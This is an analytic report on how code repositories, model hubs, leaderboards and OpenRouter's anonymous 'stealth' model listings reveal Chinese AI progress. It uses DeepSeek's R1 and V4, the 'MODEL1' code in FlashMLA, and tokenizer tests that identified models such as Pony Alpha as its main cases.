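# Code repositories, model hubs and leaderboards as indicators of foreign AI capability

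## What code repositories, model hubs and leaderboards record

AI developers post software on code repositories and trained models on model hubs, and leaderboards rank those models against others. Analysts search these public websites for signs of how capable foreign developers, especially Chinese ones, have become and what they will release next. The sites are free and constantly updated, but developers supply much of the content themselves, and because they know people are watching, they can make their work look better than it is.

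A language model, the kind of AI system behind a chatbot, consists mostly of a very long list of numbers called parameters, or weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well. Someone with the trained weights and enough hardware can run the model without its maker's help. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. With a closed model, such as OpenAI's o1, the weights stay on the company's servers, and outsiders can only send in questions and read the answers.

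People often call open-weight models "open-source", though that term properly requires more than released weights. DeepSeek (2025), a company in Hangzhou, used the phrase "fully open-source" in its announcement of R1. But the *DeepSeek R1* entry in the OSAI Index, a catalogue of how open AI models are, lists the training data as undocumented apart from a claimed total of 14.8 trillion tokens (fragments of words) in Chinese and English. People outside the company could therefore run R1 but not retrain it from the same data.

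### Repositories, model pages and rankings

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, hosts software projects. Each project has a repository, a folder containing its files and the history of changes to them. Each recorded change, called a commit, has a date, the name of the account that made it, an identifier and usually a short message. The history is the most useful part for an analyst because a programmer who adds support for a new model has to describe in code its name, its file format and how its layers fit together. If the repository is public, anyone can read that description as soon as the programmer uploads it, whether or not the company developing the model has announced it. GitHub users can also give a project a star, a public bookmark that many people take as a sign of popularity.

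Hugging Face is the main model hub, a site that hosts model weights for download, roughly as GitHub hosts code. Alibaba runs a Chinese counterpart, ModelScope. By its own count, Hugging Face grew in 2025 to 13 million users and more than two million public models (Hugging Face, 2026). Most of those models are obscure, and about half have fewer than 200 downloads.

In the months after R1's release, for example, its page on the hub listed the licence (MIT, which allows almost any use, including commercial use), 11,800 "likes", the file format and a link to the technical report. The licence file's history had a single commit, dated 20 January, with the message "Release DeepSeek-R1". The page also carried the tag "deepseek_v3", so a reader could tell that R1 shared the architecture of V3, the general-purpose model DeepSeek had released in December 2024.

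A model's size is also easy to find. Files in the format that R1 uses normally come with a parameter count, and where the count is missing, file size gives a fair estimate. R1 stores most of its weights at one byte each, so its 671 billion parameters take up about 670 gigabytes. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study by Longpre and colleagues of 851,000 models on Hugging Face, used file sizes to estimate the parameter counts that the hub did not list, which raised its coverage from 23.6% of models to 98%. A parameter count is a weak guide to ability, though. R1 is a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each token, in R1's case 37 billion parameters.

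Leaderboards relate more directly to ability. They are tables that rank models by benchmark scores or by people's votes. Most use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. One example is the 2024 papers of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school pupils. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, combines scores from several standard tests into one index. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, asks users to choose between two anonymous answers and ranks models by the results.

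If a benchmark's questions are public, they can end up in a model's training data and raise its score without any gain in ability. Researchers call this contamination. Private benchmarks reduce the risk because testers withhold the questions from developers. Leaderboards that rank models by votes avoid the problem of leaked answers, but a developer can still tune a model to please voters.

### The release of R1 and its journal article

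Analysts turned to these traces mainly for their speed, as the release of R1 shows. DeepSeek posted the weights on 20 January 2025, together with code, a technical report and the claim that R1 performed on par with o1. The same day, SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek open-sources its R1 reasoning model series* (2025) reported the model's architecture and its 671 billion parameters. By 31 January, Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, had an analysis of R1's architecture, training cost and pricing in its *Open-weight models* collection, though US share prices had already fallen sharply on the news.

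Nature published the journal article on 17 September, 240 days after DeepSeek released the weights. DeepSeek had already posted an updated version of the model, R1-0528. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* that almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning in language models might have drawn on R1 in some way. (Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. R1 was rewarded mainly for reaching correct answers.) An analyst who had waited for peer review would have missed most of the work that R1 prompted.

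Those eight months mainly added facts that nobody can learn from a model's weights. The supplement to the article put the cost of training R1 at $294,000, on top of the roughly $6 million that DeepSeek had spent on the base model. Referees drew out more detail about the training data and safety. They also obtained a statement from DeepSeek denying an accusation, in circulation since January, that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer who refereed the article, could not be certain that the denial was true, but he thought other laboratories' attempts to replicate the recipe made it plausible.

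Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, reported 79.8% on the 2024 mathematics examination and 49.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. These scores came from DeepSeek's own team, and peer review did not make them independent measurements. The weights on the hub were more useful for an outside check than the article, because anyone with the hardware could run the model and test it.

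The comparison somewhat understates how timely papers can be. DeepSeek's technical report, a preprint released in January, described the training method, so a careful reader of preprints would have learned of it without delay. The hub's advantage over a preprint is that it provides the weights, which let outsiders test the developer's claims. GitHub may have a different advantage, since code can appear before a paper does.

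### Capability, adoption and intention to release

A trace on these platforms can be evidence about capability, adoption or intention. Capability is what a model can do, adoption is how many people use it or build on it, and intention is what the developer plans to release and on what terms. Much imprecise commentary comes from confusing the three.

Scores and ranks are evidence of capability, while download counts, likes, stars and derivatives (models made by adapting another developer's weights) are imperfect evidence of adoption. *Economies of Open Intelligence* treats downloads as a proxy for relative attention and reuse, and disclaims any direct link to deployment or revenue. Hugging Face also acknowledges that likes do not always reflect use. R1's 10.9 million downloads by September 2025 made it the most popular open-weight model on the hub, but this is evidence of demand, which a free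 licence, a low price or press coverage can raise without any change in the model's capability.

A country can take the lead in leaderboard scores many months before it takes the lead in downloads. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) followed about 1,500 open language models and compared the best from each region. On the Arena leaderboard, the top Chinese open model passed the top American one in December 2024, with DeepSeek V3. China overtook the United States in cumulative downloads only in late July 2025. Anyone watching downloads alone would have dated the change seven months late and probably overestimated its size, because the Chinese lead is much wider in downloads than in scores. Lambert and Brand explain that people choosing an open model tend to pick the best one available, so a small edge in quality can produce a large edge in use.

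Intention is the hardest of the three to infer. Sometimes the evidence is a pattern of releases. Baidu, the Chinese search company, had no releases on Hugging Face in 2024 and more than 100 in 2025, while ByteDance and Tencent each increased their releases eight- or ninefold. These counts are good evidence of a change in policy after R1, but they don't show whether the new models were any good. At other times the evidence is a single commit that adds support for an unknown model, or an unfamiliar model on a public service with no developer named. Such clues are unreliable. For example, a company can write the code and then cancel the release, and the commit won't show the cancellation.

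How much weight a trace deserves depends partly on how early it appeared and whether anyone noticed it at the time. Its lead time depends on the event used for comparison. R1's weights appeared 240 days before the journal article but on the same day as DeepSeek's own announcement, so they gave no warning of the release. Noticing at the time matters because, after a launch, it is easy to find a commit that seems to point to it and forget the commits that led nowhere.

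The other test is how closely the trace followed capability as measured by someone other than the developer. R1 does fairly well here. DeepSeek chose the benchmarks behind its claim of parity with o1, but outside tests also placed R1 among strong models. Sun and colleagues tested it on ScienceAgentBench, a set of scientific tasks such as analysing and plotting data. R1 was not the most accurate model, but it was among the best at balancing ability against cost, which is a respectable result, though more modest than January's headline.

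Even a trace that passes both tests reflects only what a developer has chosen to make public. A laboratory's best unreleased model has no public weights and may have no public rank. "The frontier", meaning the highest capability any model has reached, can therefore refer to two different levels, depending on whether unreleased models count.

### Who watches, and for what purpose

Hugging Face publishes periodic reviews of which countries and companies are gaining ground on its hub, using data only partly available to outsiders. The company benefits when open models look important, which could bias its commentary.

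Lambert and Brand's report belongs to the ATOM Project, a campaign for more and better open models from American developers. Since July 2025 they have collected public data daily on the models they track, chiefly to measure adoption, and they draw on Arena and Artificial Analysis for performance. Epoch AI focuses more on how far open models trail the best closed ones in capability, and how soon frontier abilities become available to everyone. It also runs open models itself, and in October 2026 it reported that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. The attacks cost roughly $1,000 each and worked on six releases. When the question is how soon such abilities spread, the model's availability for anyone to download matters more than its developer's nationality.

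In 2025 the US government assigned particular offices to track foreign models. On 3 June the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the standards institute NIST. CAISI's duties include assessing the capabilities of "U.S. and adversary AI systems", the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition. This list rightly separates capability from adoption. CAISI also looks for security vulnerabilities and hidden malicious behaviour in adversaries' models.

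In July the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) recommended that the intelligence agencies, the Department of Energy, CAISI and two White House bodies work together to collect and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier projects with possible national security implications. It separately recommended that CAISI study Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with Communist Party talking points. That study would evaluate the content of the models' output, and an extremely capable model could do badly on it.

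U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), part of the annual defence act passed in December, requires the Pentagon to set up a steering committee by 1 April 2026. The committee's tasks include assessing where adversaries' use of AI may be heading, including any pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work). Its report is due by 31 January 2027, and the unclassified part must be public.

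Neither the Commerce statement nor Section 1535 specifies what evidence the officials should use. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, June 2026), a congressman's draft addition to the next defence bill, was more explicit. It called for a Pentagon cell to monitor Chinese progress continuously, with timely access to classified reporting, and for a classified assessment at least once a year.

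## DeepSeek's public releases before January 2025

These official efforts to track foreign models came after US stocks lost more than $1 trillion in value on 27 January 2025, seven days after DeepSeek released R1. Meyer (2025), in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*, judged that the news had caught the administration off guard too. President Trump called it a "wake-up call" for American companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill*. Senator Ted Cruz blamed the Biden administration's AI policies, while Senator John Cornyn thought American companies could build on DeepSeek's technology if it was valid. Washington Examiner's *DeepSeek arrival* reported that Representative John Moolenaar wanted stronger export controls.

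By January 2025, DeepSeek had been publishing models, code and papers for more than a year. If public releases can ever give early warning of foreign AI capability, they should have done so in this case.

### From the first code models to R1

| Date | Release | What outsiders received | Time before the market fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | DeepSeek Coder, DeepSeek LLM | Weights and code, with papers later | 14 months |
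| May 2024 | DeepSeek-V2 | Weights and a paper | 8 months |
| June 2024 | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | Weights and a paper | 7 months |
| November 2024 | R1-Lite-Preview | A chat service, no weights | About 10 weeks |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | Weights, code and a technical report | 1 month |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | Weights, code and a technical report | 7 days |

AI Archive's *The Whale*, an unsigned history, dates DeepSeek's first models to November 2023. *DeepSeek-Coder* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) described the code models two months later and gave a GitHub address for them. The models had between 1.3 billion and 33 billion parameters, and DeepSeek had trained them from scratch on 2 trillion tokens. The largest beat OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, but not GPT-4, on most of the team's coding tests. An outsider could also learn that DeepSeek trained its models with software from High-Flyer,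 the Chinese hedge fund that owns DeepSeek. This evidence suggested that DeepSeek had a competent team and a rich owner but was some way behind the frontier.

V2 deserved more attention than it got, because it contained the ideas that later made DeepSeek's models cheap. A language model keeps a working memory of the text it is processing, which takes up more of the chip as the text grows. V2 compressed this memory with a method called multi-head latent attention, making the model cheaper to run. Its mixture-of-experts design, with many small experts, reduced the cost of training. DeepSeek kept both methods for V3. An engineer who read the V2 paper in mid-2024 could have seen that the company was trying to get more out of a limited supply of chips.

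A month later DeepSeek released a coding version of V2, trained on another 6 trillion tokens. *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (2024) evaluated the model on programming, mathematics and general language. *SolEval* (2025), a benchmark for code that runs on blockchains, lists it as comparable to GPT-4 Turbo on coding tasks. In five months, DeepSeek had gone from comparing its models with GPT-3.5 Turbo to comparing them with GPT-4 Turbo. DeepSeek made both comparisons itself, but outsiders could check them using the weights.

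OpenAI's o1 introduced "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Less than three months later, in November 2024, DeepSeek put a preview of its own reasoning model online, a week before Alibaba did the same with QwQ, according to *Uncomfortably close*. People could try the preview on DeepSeek's website but couldn't download it, so it didn't reveal the model's size or architecture.

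Some people noticed DeepSeek before R1. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had said in May that the United States led China by two to three years. RADII's *Underdog Chinese AI DeepSeek Shakes Up the Tech World* recounts that by November, after the preview and a strong model from Alibaba, he admitted he was shocked. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, called DeepSeek the "quiet giant" leading China's AI race and translated an interview that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had given in July. Three weeks before R1, ArnoldIT's *Chinese AI Lab Deepseek Grinds Ahead…Allegedly* (2024), a blog post of 31 December, repeated ChinaTalk's account, including DeepSeek's commitment to release all its models openly, which was direct evidence of the company's intentions.

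The most informative document was the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, released in late December 2024. It gave the parameter count and the amount of training text, both of which carried over to R1, as well as the number of chips in the cluster (2,048) and the computing time. DeepSeek reported a score of 59.1% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, and claimed performance comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the leading American models, though it said V3 was slightly behind Claude on software engineering.

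In the same report, DeepSeek explained that V3 had learned some of its reasoning from a model in the "DeepSeek R1 series", none of which it had yet released for download. A careful reader therefore knew in December, nearly a month before the release that moved the markets, that DeepSeek had a reasoning model good enough to help train its general-purpose model.

### The Arena crossing in December 2024

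V3 also put China ahead of the United States among open models on Arena in December 2024. Lambert and Brand dated this change using Arena's style-adjusted scores, which reduce the advantage of long or heavily formatted answers. The leading Chinese open model also overtook its American rival late in 2024 on the Artificial Analysis index, which is based on benchmarks. Because the two measures are so different, their agreement makes it unlikely that V3 was merely good at pleasing voters.

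Lambert and Brand compared only open models, and most of the strongest American models were closed. China had taken the open-model lead, mainly from Meta's Llama series, but was still behind the overall frontier. The size of its lead is a little uncertain because Lambert and Brand plotted each region's best score so far and did not lower the line when a score later slipped. This makes the leader's advance look smoother than it was.

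The crossing was also harder to see then than it is now. Arena's rankings were public in December 2024, but Lambert and Brand's comparison by region dates from 2026. To see the change at the time, an analyst would have had to think of removing the closed models from the table, sorting the rest by country and keeping the results from earlier months. The work itself would have taken perhaps an afternoon.

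### What the $5.6 million covered

The best-known number from the V3 report is the training cost, and people have often misread it. Pre-training, the main stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, took 2,664,000 chip-hours. Extending the length of text that V3 could handle took another 119,000, and the final stage, which makes the model useful as an assistant, took 5,000. DeepSeek multiplied the total by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour:

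2,788,000 hours × $2 = $5.576 million

The training run amounts to about 57 days of work on 2,048 H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had cut down for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. DeepSeek used its own cluster, so the $5.576 million is an estimate of what it would cost to rent the chips for one successful training run, rather than an amount that anyone paid.

Right after the total, DeepSeek disclosed the main omission, which was the cost of earlier research and trial experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. Because the figure is based on chip rental, it also leaves out salaries and the cost of gathering the data. The cost table has no line for training the R1-series model used to train V3 to reason. DeepSeek later costed R1's own training at the same rate of $2 per chip-hour, for 147,000 chip-hours. It also mentioned preparatory experiments on a 30-billion-parameter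 model, using older A100 chips, but gave no cost for them.

Within these limits the number is believable. A common rule of thumb puts training at six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, which for V3 gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

That is about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip over the reported pre-training hours, or roughly a third of an H800's rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic. DeepSeek did much of the work in faster 8-bit arithmetic, so the claim does not require extraordinary hardware performance. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses a different method and predicts about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the reported 2.8 million. Its predicted cost is only $2.9 million, mostly because it assumes cheaper computing.

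These checks rely on DeepSeek's own count of training tokens, which outsiders can't confirm from the weights as they can the number of parameters. If the company had trained on twice as much text, the true computing time would be about twice as long and the weights would look the same. The checks therefore show that DeepSeek's numbers are consistent with each other, but they can't rule out that several are wrong in the same direction.

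*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which is a fairer comparison than most January commentary made. Training Llama took 30.84 million GPU hours, 11 times V3's total, on H100s, which are better chips than V3's, yet V3 performed as well or better. Most of the gap exists because Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, while V3 uses 37 billion, about one eleventh as many. V3's efficiency came largely from a design that DeepSeek had already published with V2.

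CSIS's *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* stated that DeepSeek had released R1 at a small fraction of OpenAI's costs. The published figure is too narrow to support this claim, since it covers one training run of one model and excludes the research that made the run possible. The figure had been public for a month when share prices fell, so investors were reacting partly to old news, which some of them probably misunderstood.

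### What the releases left out

An analyst could infer little about DeepSeek's total resources from V3's weights and report. DeepSeek used the 2,048 chips to train one model and may have had many more. UTS's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI* reports that DeepSeek started with a stockpile of 10,000 A100s and needed more to compete. Liang told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem was export controls on advanced chips, and had never been funding. An analyst interested in DeepSeek's next model would have learned more from that interview than from the file sizes on Hugging Face.

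The origin of the training data was just as hard to determine, and the weights could not settle the dispute over it. On 29 January Semafor's *US raises DeepSeek security concerns* (2025) reported that the White House's AI adviser saw "substantial evidence" for the accusation that R1 had learned from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek later denied copying those models on purpose but acknowledged that the web pages in V3's training data contained many answers generated by them.

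Outsiders could tell from the preview and the V3 report that an R1 series existed, but not how far the downloadable version would surpass the preview or when DeepSeek would publish it.

### Was January 2025 a failure of warning?

The surprise has three possible explanations: DeepSeek gave no public signal of its progress, it gave a signal that nobody read, or people read the signal and misjudged it.

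The timeline leaves little doubt that there were public signals of DeepSeek's capability. Its papers and weights were online whether or not anyone discussed them, and The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'* describes admiring profiles in the Chinese press as early as 2023. The only support for the opposite view is the company's obscurity. INSEAD Knowledge points out that DeepSeek was missing from the 2024 Hurun list of China's top 50 AI enterprises, and Schneider, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote in *DeepSeek* that even people in China's AI community rarely mentioned it before December 2024. The public signal was really late only for reasoning models, where it began with the November preview.

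Neglect explains much more of the surprise, at least in Washington. Brian Chau, a writer on technology policy, recalled in *From the New World*, "At no point in 2024 did I hear DeepSeek mentioned in Washington." Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford, said on a Hoover Institution podcast (2025) that the news had surprised investors and the CIA but none of the university's AI faculty, who had followed the company for a couple of years. Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026), in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, blame too little contact between officials and the researchers who understood Chinese AI better.

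The evidence that DeepSeek shocked policymakers but not researchers is weaker than it looks. Langan Riekhof and Lin cite Zegart's podcast for the policymakers' reaction and a discussion among Stanford faculty for the researchers', so both accounts come from much the same circle. All of these people were also speaking after the event, and may remember knowing more beforehand than they did. Some people in government had already come across DeepSeek. The Cipher Brief mentions reports that Pentagon employees were using its chatbot in the autumn of 2024. The article adds that much of what the intelligence agencies knew is classified, so any verdict on them is provisional.

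Many people outside government had noticed the signs of Chinese AI progress, although those whose surprise mattered most had not. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, had published several pieces on DeepSeek's capabilities. While President Biden was still in office, The Wire China's *Chinese AI Companies Are Catching Up Despite U.S. Restrictions* reported that experts considered China's leading models on a par with American ones.

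The best evidence of misjudgement comes from OpenAI. Katrina Mulligan, who handles the company's relations with the military and intelligence agencies, said her team briefed senior US officials before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. The team told them that OpenAI was four to six months ahead of its competitors. DeepSeek became famous five months later, The Washington Times (2025) reported. The estimate was therefore about right, but Mulligan said OpenAI had not expected the first laboratory to catch up to be Chinese.

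This episode also complicates the claim that experts were not surprised. Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote that DeepSeek had stunned many researchers as well as investors (Froman 2025, in *DeepSeek*, a collection of reactions from 31 January). Both accounts can be true, because many researchers knew that DeepSeek was good but fewer expected it to reproduce OpenAI's newest method so quickly.

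A wrong assumption about hardware probably explains much of the surprise at DeepSeek. Langan Riekhof and Lin argue that China watchers thought AI could advance only through better chips, and failed to imagine that engineers short of chips would write software to suit the ones they had. People who already doubted that assumption were better prepared. Defense One (2025) found that AI researchers pursuing cheaper approaches had not been surprised.

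*Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) argues against sorting warnings simply into successes and failures, and January 2025 is a good example of why. Most officials and investors had neglected DeepSeek's releases, while OpenAI and the officials it briefed had misjudged who would catch up. Better monitoring of GitHub and Hugging Face would have helped the first group, but it would have done little for someone who had already seen V3 and still believed that China was years behind.

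Even someone who understood both releases perfectly would have had only modest notice of R1, since the preview came two months before it and the V3 report less than one month before. Together they supported a forecast that DeepSeek would soon release a strong reasoning model, probably with open weights, but they gave no reason to expect the stock market to lose a trillion dollars a week after R1's release.

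## Signs of unreleased models in DeepSeek's code and on OpenRouter

After R1, many more people watched for DeepSeek's next flagship model, which they expected to be called V4. In early 2026 they looked for signs of it in code DeepSeek had published for an unknown model, and among the unnamed models appearing on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes users' questions to dozens of AI models through a single interface. Readers of the code worked out a good deal of V4's design three months before its release. On OpenRouter, many people mistook a model made by the phone company Xiaomi for V4.

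### MODEL1 in the FlashMLA repository

*DeepSeek reveals MODEL1 architecture in GitHub update ahead of V4* (Gülen, 2026) reported in January that the name "MODEL1" occurred 28 times across 114 files of FlashMLA, one of DeepSeek's public GitHub repositories. (At most 28 files can contain the name, so 114 is presumably the number of files searched.) TechNode, a news site on Chinese technology, noted that the code listed MODEL1 alongside "V32", the label for V3.2, which DeepSeek had released in December. Developers concluded that MODEL1 had its own architecture.

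FlashMLA is a set of kernels, small programs that run directly on a graphics chip, for computing attention. Attention is the step in which a language model identifies which earlier text is relevant to the next token. For each token, the model computes a "key", used to judge relevance, and a "value", which holds the content to pass on. It stores both in the KV cache, the working memory that DeepSeek had compressed in V2 with multi-head latent attention (the "MLA" in the library's name). McCormick (2025) explains that DeepSeek's method stores 512 numbers per token instead of the roughly 7,000 in the token's full representation.

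A kernel must read each of those numbers from an exact position in the chip's memory, so DeepSeek's engineers couldn't add support for a new model without disclosing its cache layout.

V3.2 uses 656 bytes of cache per token at each layer. The 512 compressed numbers take one byte each, in an 8-bit format called FP8. Another 16 bytes hold scale factors, which restore the rounded numbers to their proper range, and 64 numbers that record the token's position take two bytes each:

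512 + 16 + (64 × 2) = 656 bytes

PaperAgent, in *Inside DeepSeek’s FlashMLA Update*, a blog post on one of the commits, found that MODEL1 needed only 576 bytes. (The post gives the first part of the older block as 128 bytes, but the parts would then add up to just 272.) The code also fixed the size of both keys and values at 512 numbers. One arrangement that fits both findings is 448 one-byte numbers and 64 two-byte position numbers, with the scale factors stored separately:

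448 + (64 × 2) = 576 bytes

The equal key and value sizes were a useful clue. In the earlier design, according to DeepSeek's *FlashMLA* documentation, a key has 576 numbers and a value has 512, because only the key includes the position numbers. If MODEL1's keys and values were the same size, one stored entry could serve as both. Gülen mentions a related finding from Reddit that MODEL1's values carried position information too.

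The commit also had parameters for an extra cache, with its own list of which entries to read. DeepSeek had removed a label that tied this cache to MODEL1, but the label was still visible in the commit history. Developers also noticed changes to sparse attention, in which a model uses only the most relevant earlier tokens to save computation on long texts. V3.2 already used sparse attention, so a new version suggested that DeepSeek was trying to further reduce the computation needed for very long texts. The code supported Nvidia's Hopper generation of chips, which includes the H800s used for V3, and its successor, Blackwell.

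TechNode reported that some developers expected the new model to use two techniques that DeepSeek's researchers had recently published papers on. The first, mHC, is a new way of carrying information from one layer to the next. The second, Engram, is a memory module that looks up basic facts instead of computing them afresh.

### How the guesses compared with V4

DeepSeek released preview versions of V4-Pro and V4-Flash on 24 April. It had not commented on MODEL1 when the code came to light, so the evidence linking MODEL1 to V4 is the close match between their designs.

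V4's sparse attention builds on V3.2's. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* describes a method that merges cache entries, leaving a quarter as many, and then selects the most relevant merged entries for each new token. Other layers use a cruder method that compresses 128 tokens into one entry, according to *DeepSeek V4* (2026), a summary of the model's configuration file and technical report. The AI writer Sebastian Raschka adds that V4's keys and values share their entries, as the equal sizes had suggested in January. V4 also keeps the most recent text uncompressed, so it needs a second store besides the merged entries, which is probably what the extra cache was for.

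The code gave little indication of how much memory V4 would save. MODEL1's block is 12% smaller than V3.2's, but for a text of one million tokens, Raschka puts V4-Pro's whole cache at 10% of V3.2's size and V4-Flash's at 7%. Nearly all of the saving comes from storing fewer entries, which an analyst could not have inferred from the size of one entry. To predict the saving, an analyst would have had to guess the purpose of the extra cache.

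V4 does use FP8, but it also uses a 4-bit format, FP4, for its experts and for the component that selects cache entries. *DeepSeek V4* lists two new pieces of architecture, the attention method and mHC, but not Engram. The developers who had read the two papers were therefore right about mHC and wrong about Engram. FlashMLA deals only with attention, so it could not have shown whether V4 would use either one, or how large V4-Pro would be. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, more than twice as many as V3. DeepSeek added them by making the experts larger and more numerous while keeping the rest of the network the same shape.

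The chip support was accurate but easy to misread, because DeepSeek wrote FlashMLA for Nvidia's chips and work for other chips would not appear there. The Next Web's *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its ‘Sputnik moment’* reported that DeepSeek had worked with the Chinese chipmakers Huawei and Cambricon to tune V4 for their hardware, and had given Nvidia and AMD no early access. An official studying how DeepSeek was coping with export controls would have learned more from this article than from the repository.

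Gülen's article said that the GitHub discovery suggested a launch in mid-February, to coincide with the Lunar New Year. V4 came out 66 days after the holiday, which fell on 17 February. The predicted date came from earlier press reports, not from the code, and the GitHub discovery only made it seem more reliable. By March, Chinese outlets were correctly reporting that V4 could launch as early as April.

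In January, Gülen mentioned reports that V4 might beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's models at coding in internal tests. DeepSeek's own announcement in April put V4 three to six months behind the leading models. Nobody could have checked either claim from FlashMLA, because a kernel runs equally well whatever the quality of the model.

### Early disclosure through shared software

Code in repositories that a developer doesn't own can also reveal its unreleased models. Many people run open-weight models with shared software, such as Hugging Face's Transformers library or vLLM, a program for serving models to many users at once. These projects need new code to run a model with a new architecture, so a developer that wants its model to work on release day has to submit that code publicly in advance. The code's default settings may reveal the model's size.

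GLM-5, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), became known partly through such signs in February 2026. *GLM-5 Emerges First, Built on DeepSeek Tech, Triggering a 40% Stock Surge*, a post by Old Zhang's AI Learning, described a model with 745 billion parameters that reused DeepSeek V3's architecture and had sparse attention, and pointed to its coming integration into Transformers. Z.ai released GLM-5 on 11 February. Hugging Face's *GLM-5* gives its size as 744 billion parameters and confirms that it uses DeepSeek's sparse attention. Outsiders can't count a model's parameters by chatting with it, so such exact details probably came from code.

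A submission to shared software is better evidence that a company intends to release a model's weights than the model's name in the company's own library. DeepSeek would need FlashMLA to support a new model even if it never released the weights, but it would have little reason to add the model to Transformers unless it expected other people to run it. Such submissions may give little warning, however, because developers can leave them until shortly before release. Readers of the GLM-5 post had a few days' notice at most.

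### Pony Alpha and the tokenizer test

By then, the public could already use GLM-5 without knowing it. OpenRouter lists what it calls stealth models under code names, without naming their developers. For example, OpenRouter explained on its page for *Ox Alpha* that an anonymous third party had developed and was running the model, and that OpenRouter only passed on requests. The developer gets to test its model under heavy use and receives feedback unaffected by its reputation. It can usually keep the users' questions as well. Some developers test unnamed models on Arena for similar reasons.

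American companies had done this before. Quasar Alpha turned out to be OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and Sherlock Alpha was Grok 4.1 Fast, from Elon Musk's company xAI. Three Chinese models followed in 2026:

| Code name | Appeared | Maker confirmed | Main guesses | Actual model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pony Alpha | 6 February | 11 February | GLM-5 | GLM-5, from Z.ai |
| Hunter Alpha | 11 March | 18 March | DeepSeek V4 | Early build of MiMo-V2-Pro, from Xiaomi |
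| Ox Alpha | 20 August | 26 August | A GLM model, Microsoft's MAI 2 | GLM-5.3-Flash, from Z.ai |

Early guesses about Pony Alpha included DeepSeek V4, a new Grok and a version of Anthropic's Claude. Two days after the model appeared, the blog post *Identifying Pony Alpha* (2026) narrowed the list of candidates by examining its tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens before a model reads it. Developers tend to have their own tokenizer and keep it for a long time, because a model learns from text the tokenizer has already split.

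The test relies on the token count returned with every answer. The blogger sent a short message and noted the count, then sent the same message with some test text added. If the count rose from 2,014 to 2,018, the added text took up four tokens. Subtracting the first count from the second cancels out the tokens in any hidden instructions, whose length an outsider doesn't know. The blogger then ran the same test strings through four published tokenizers and compared the results.

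Pony Alpha's token counts matched those of GLM-4, an earlier Z.ai model, on 16 of 17 test strings. Six of the strings gave the same count with all of the tokenizers compared, so only the other eleven distinguish between the tokenizers. On those eleven, GLM-4 matched ten times, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 five times, and DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3 four times each. A row of 15 digits took nine tokens with Pony Alpha and GLM-4, but not with the others. A pair of control markers that GLM models use took two tokens with Pony Alpha and GLM-4, and at least six with the others.

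The exception was a string of three emoji, which took seven tokens instead of nine. The blogger saw this as a sign that Z.ai had updated its tokenizer for a newer model. This conclusion was correct, but the reasoning was somewhat weak, since a match would also have been treated as evidence for GLM.

A tokenizer can identify a family of models but not a version. The blogger inferred that the GLM model was GLM-5 because people expected Z.ai to release GLM-5 that month. Others found that Pony Alpha's replies to certain prompts identified it as GLM, and some pointed out that the Year of the Horse was about to begin.

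### Why people took Hunter Alpha for DeepSeek V4

Hunter Alpha's profile on OpenRouter listed one trillion parameters and a context window (the amount of text a model can handle at once) of one million tokens. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, carried a Reuters report on the speculation. In Reuters' tests, the chatbot would not name its developer, but it described itself as a Chinese model trained mainly in Chinese and gave May 2025 as the end of its training data, the same cutoff that DeepSeek's chatbot reported.

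These clues were weak because they could fit several companies' models. Hunter Alpha's size and context window resembled what Chinese media expected of V4, so people were comparing an unknown model with a rumour. The rumour was right about the context window of a million tokens but wrong about the size, since V4-Pro was 60% larger than Hunter Alpha.

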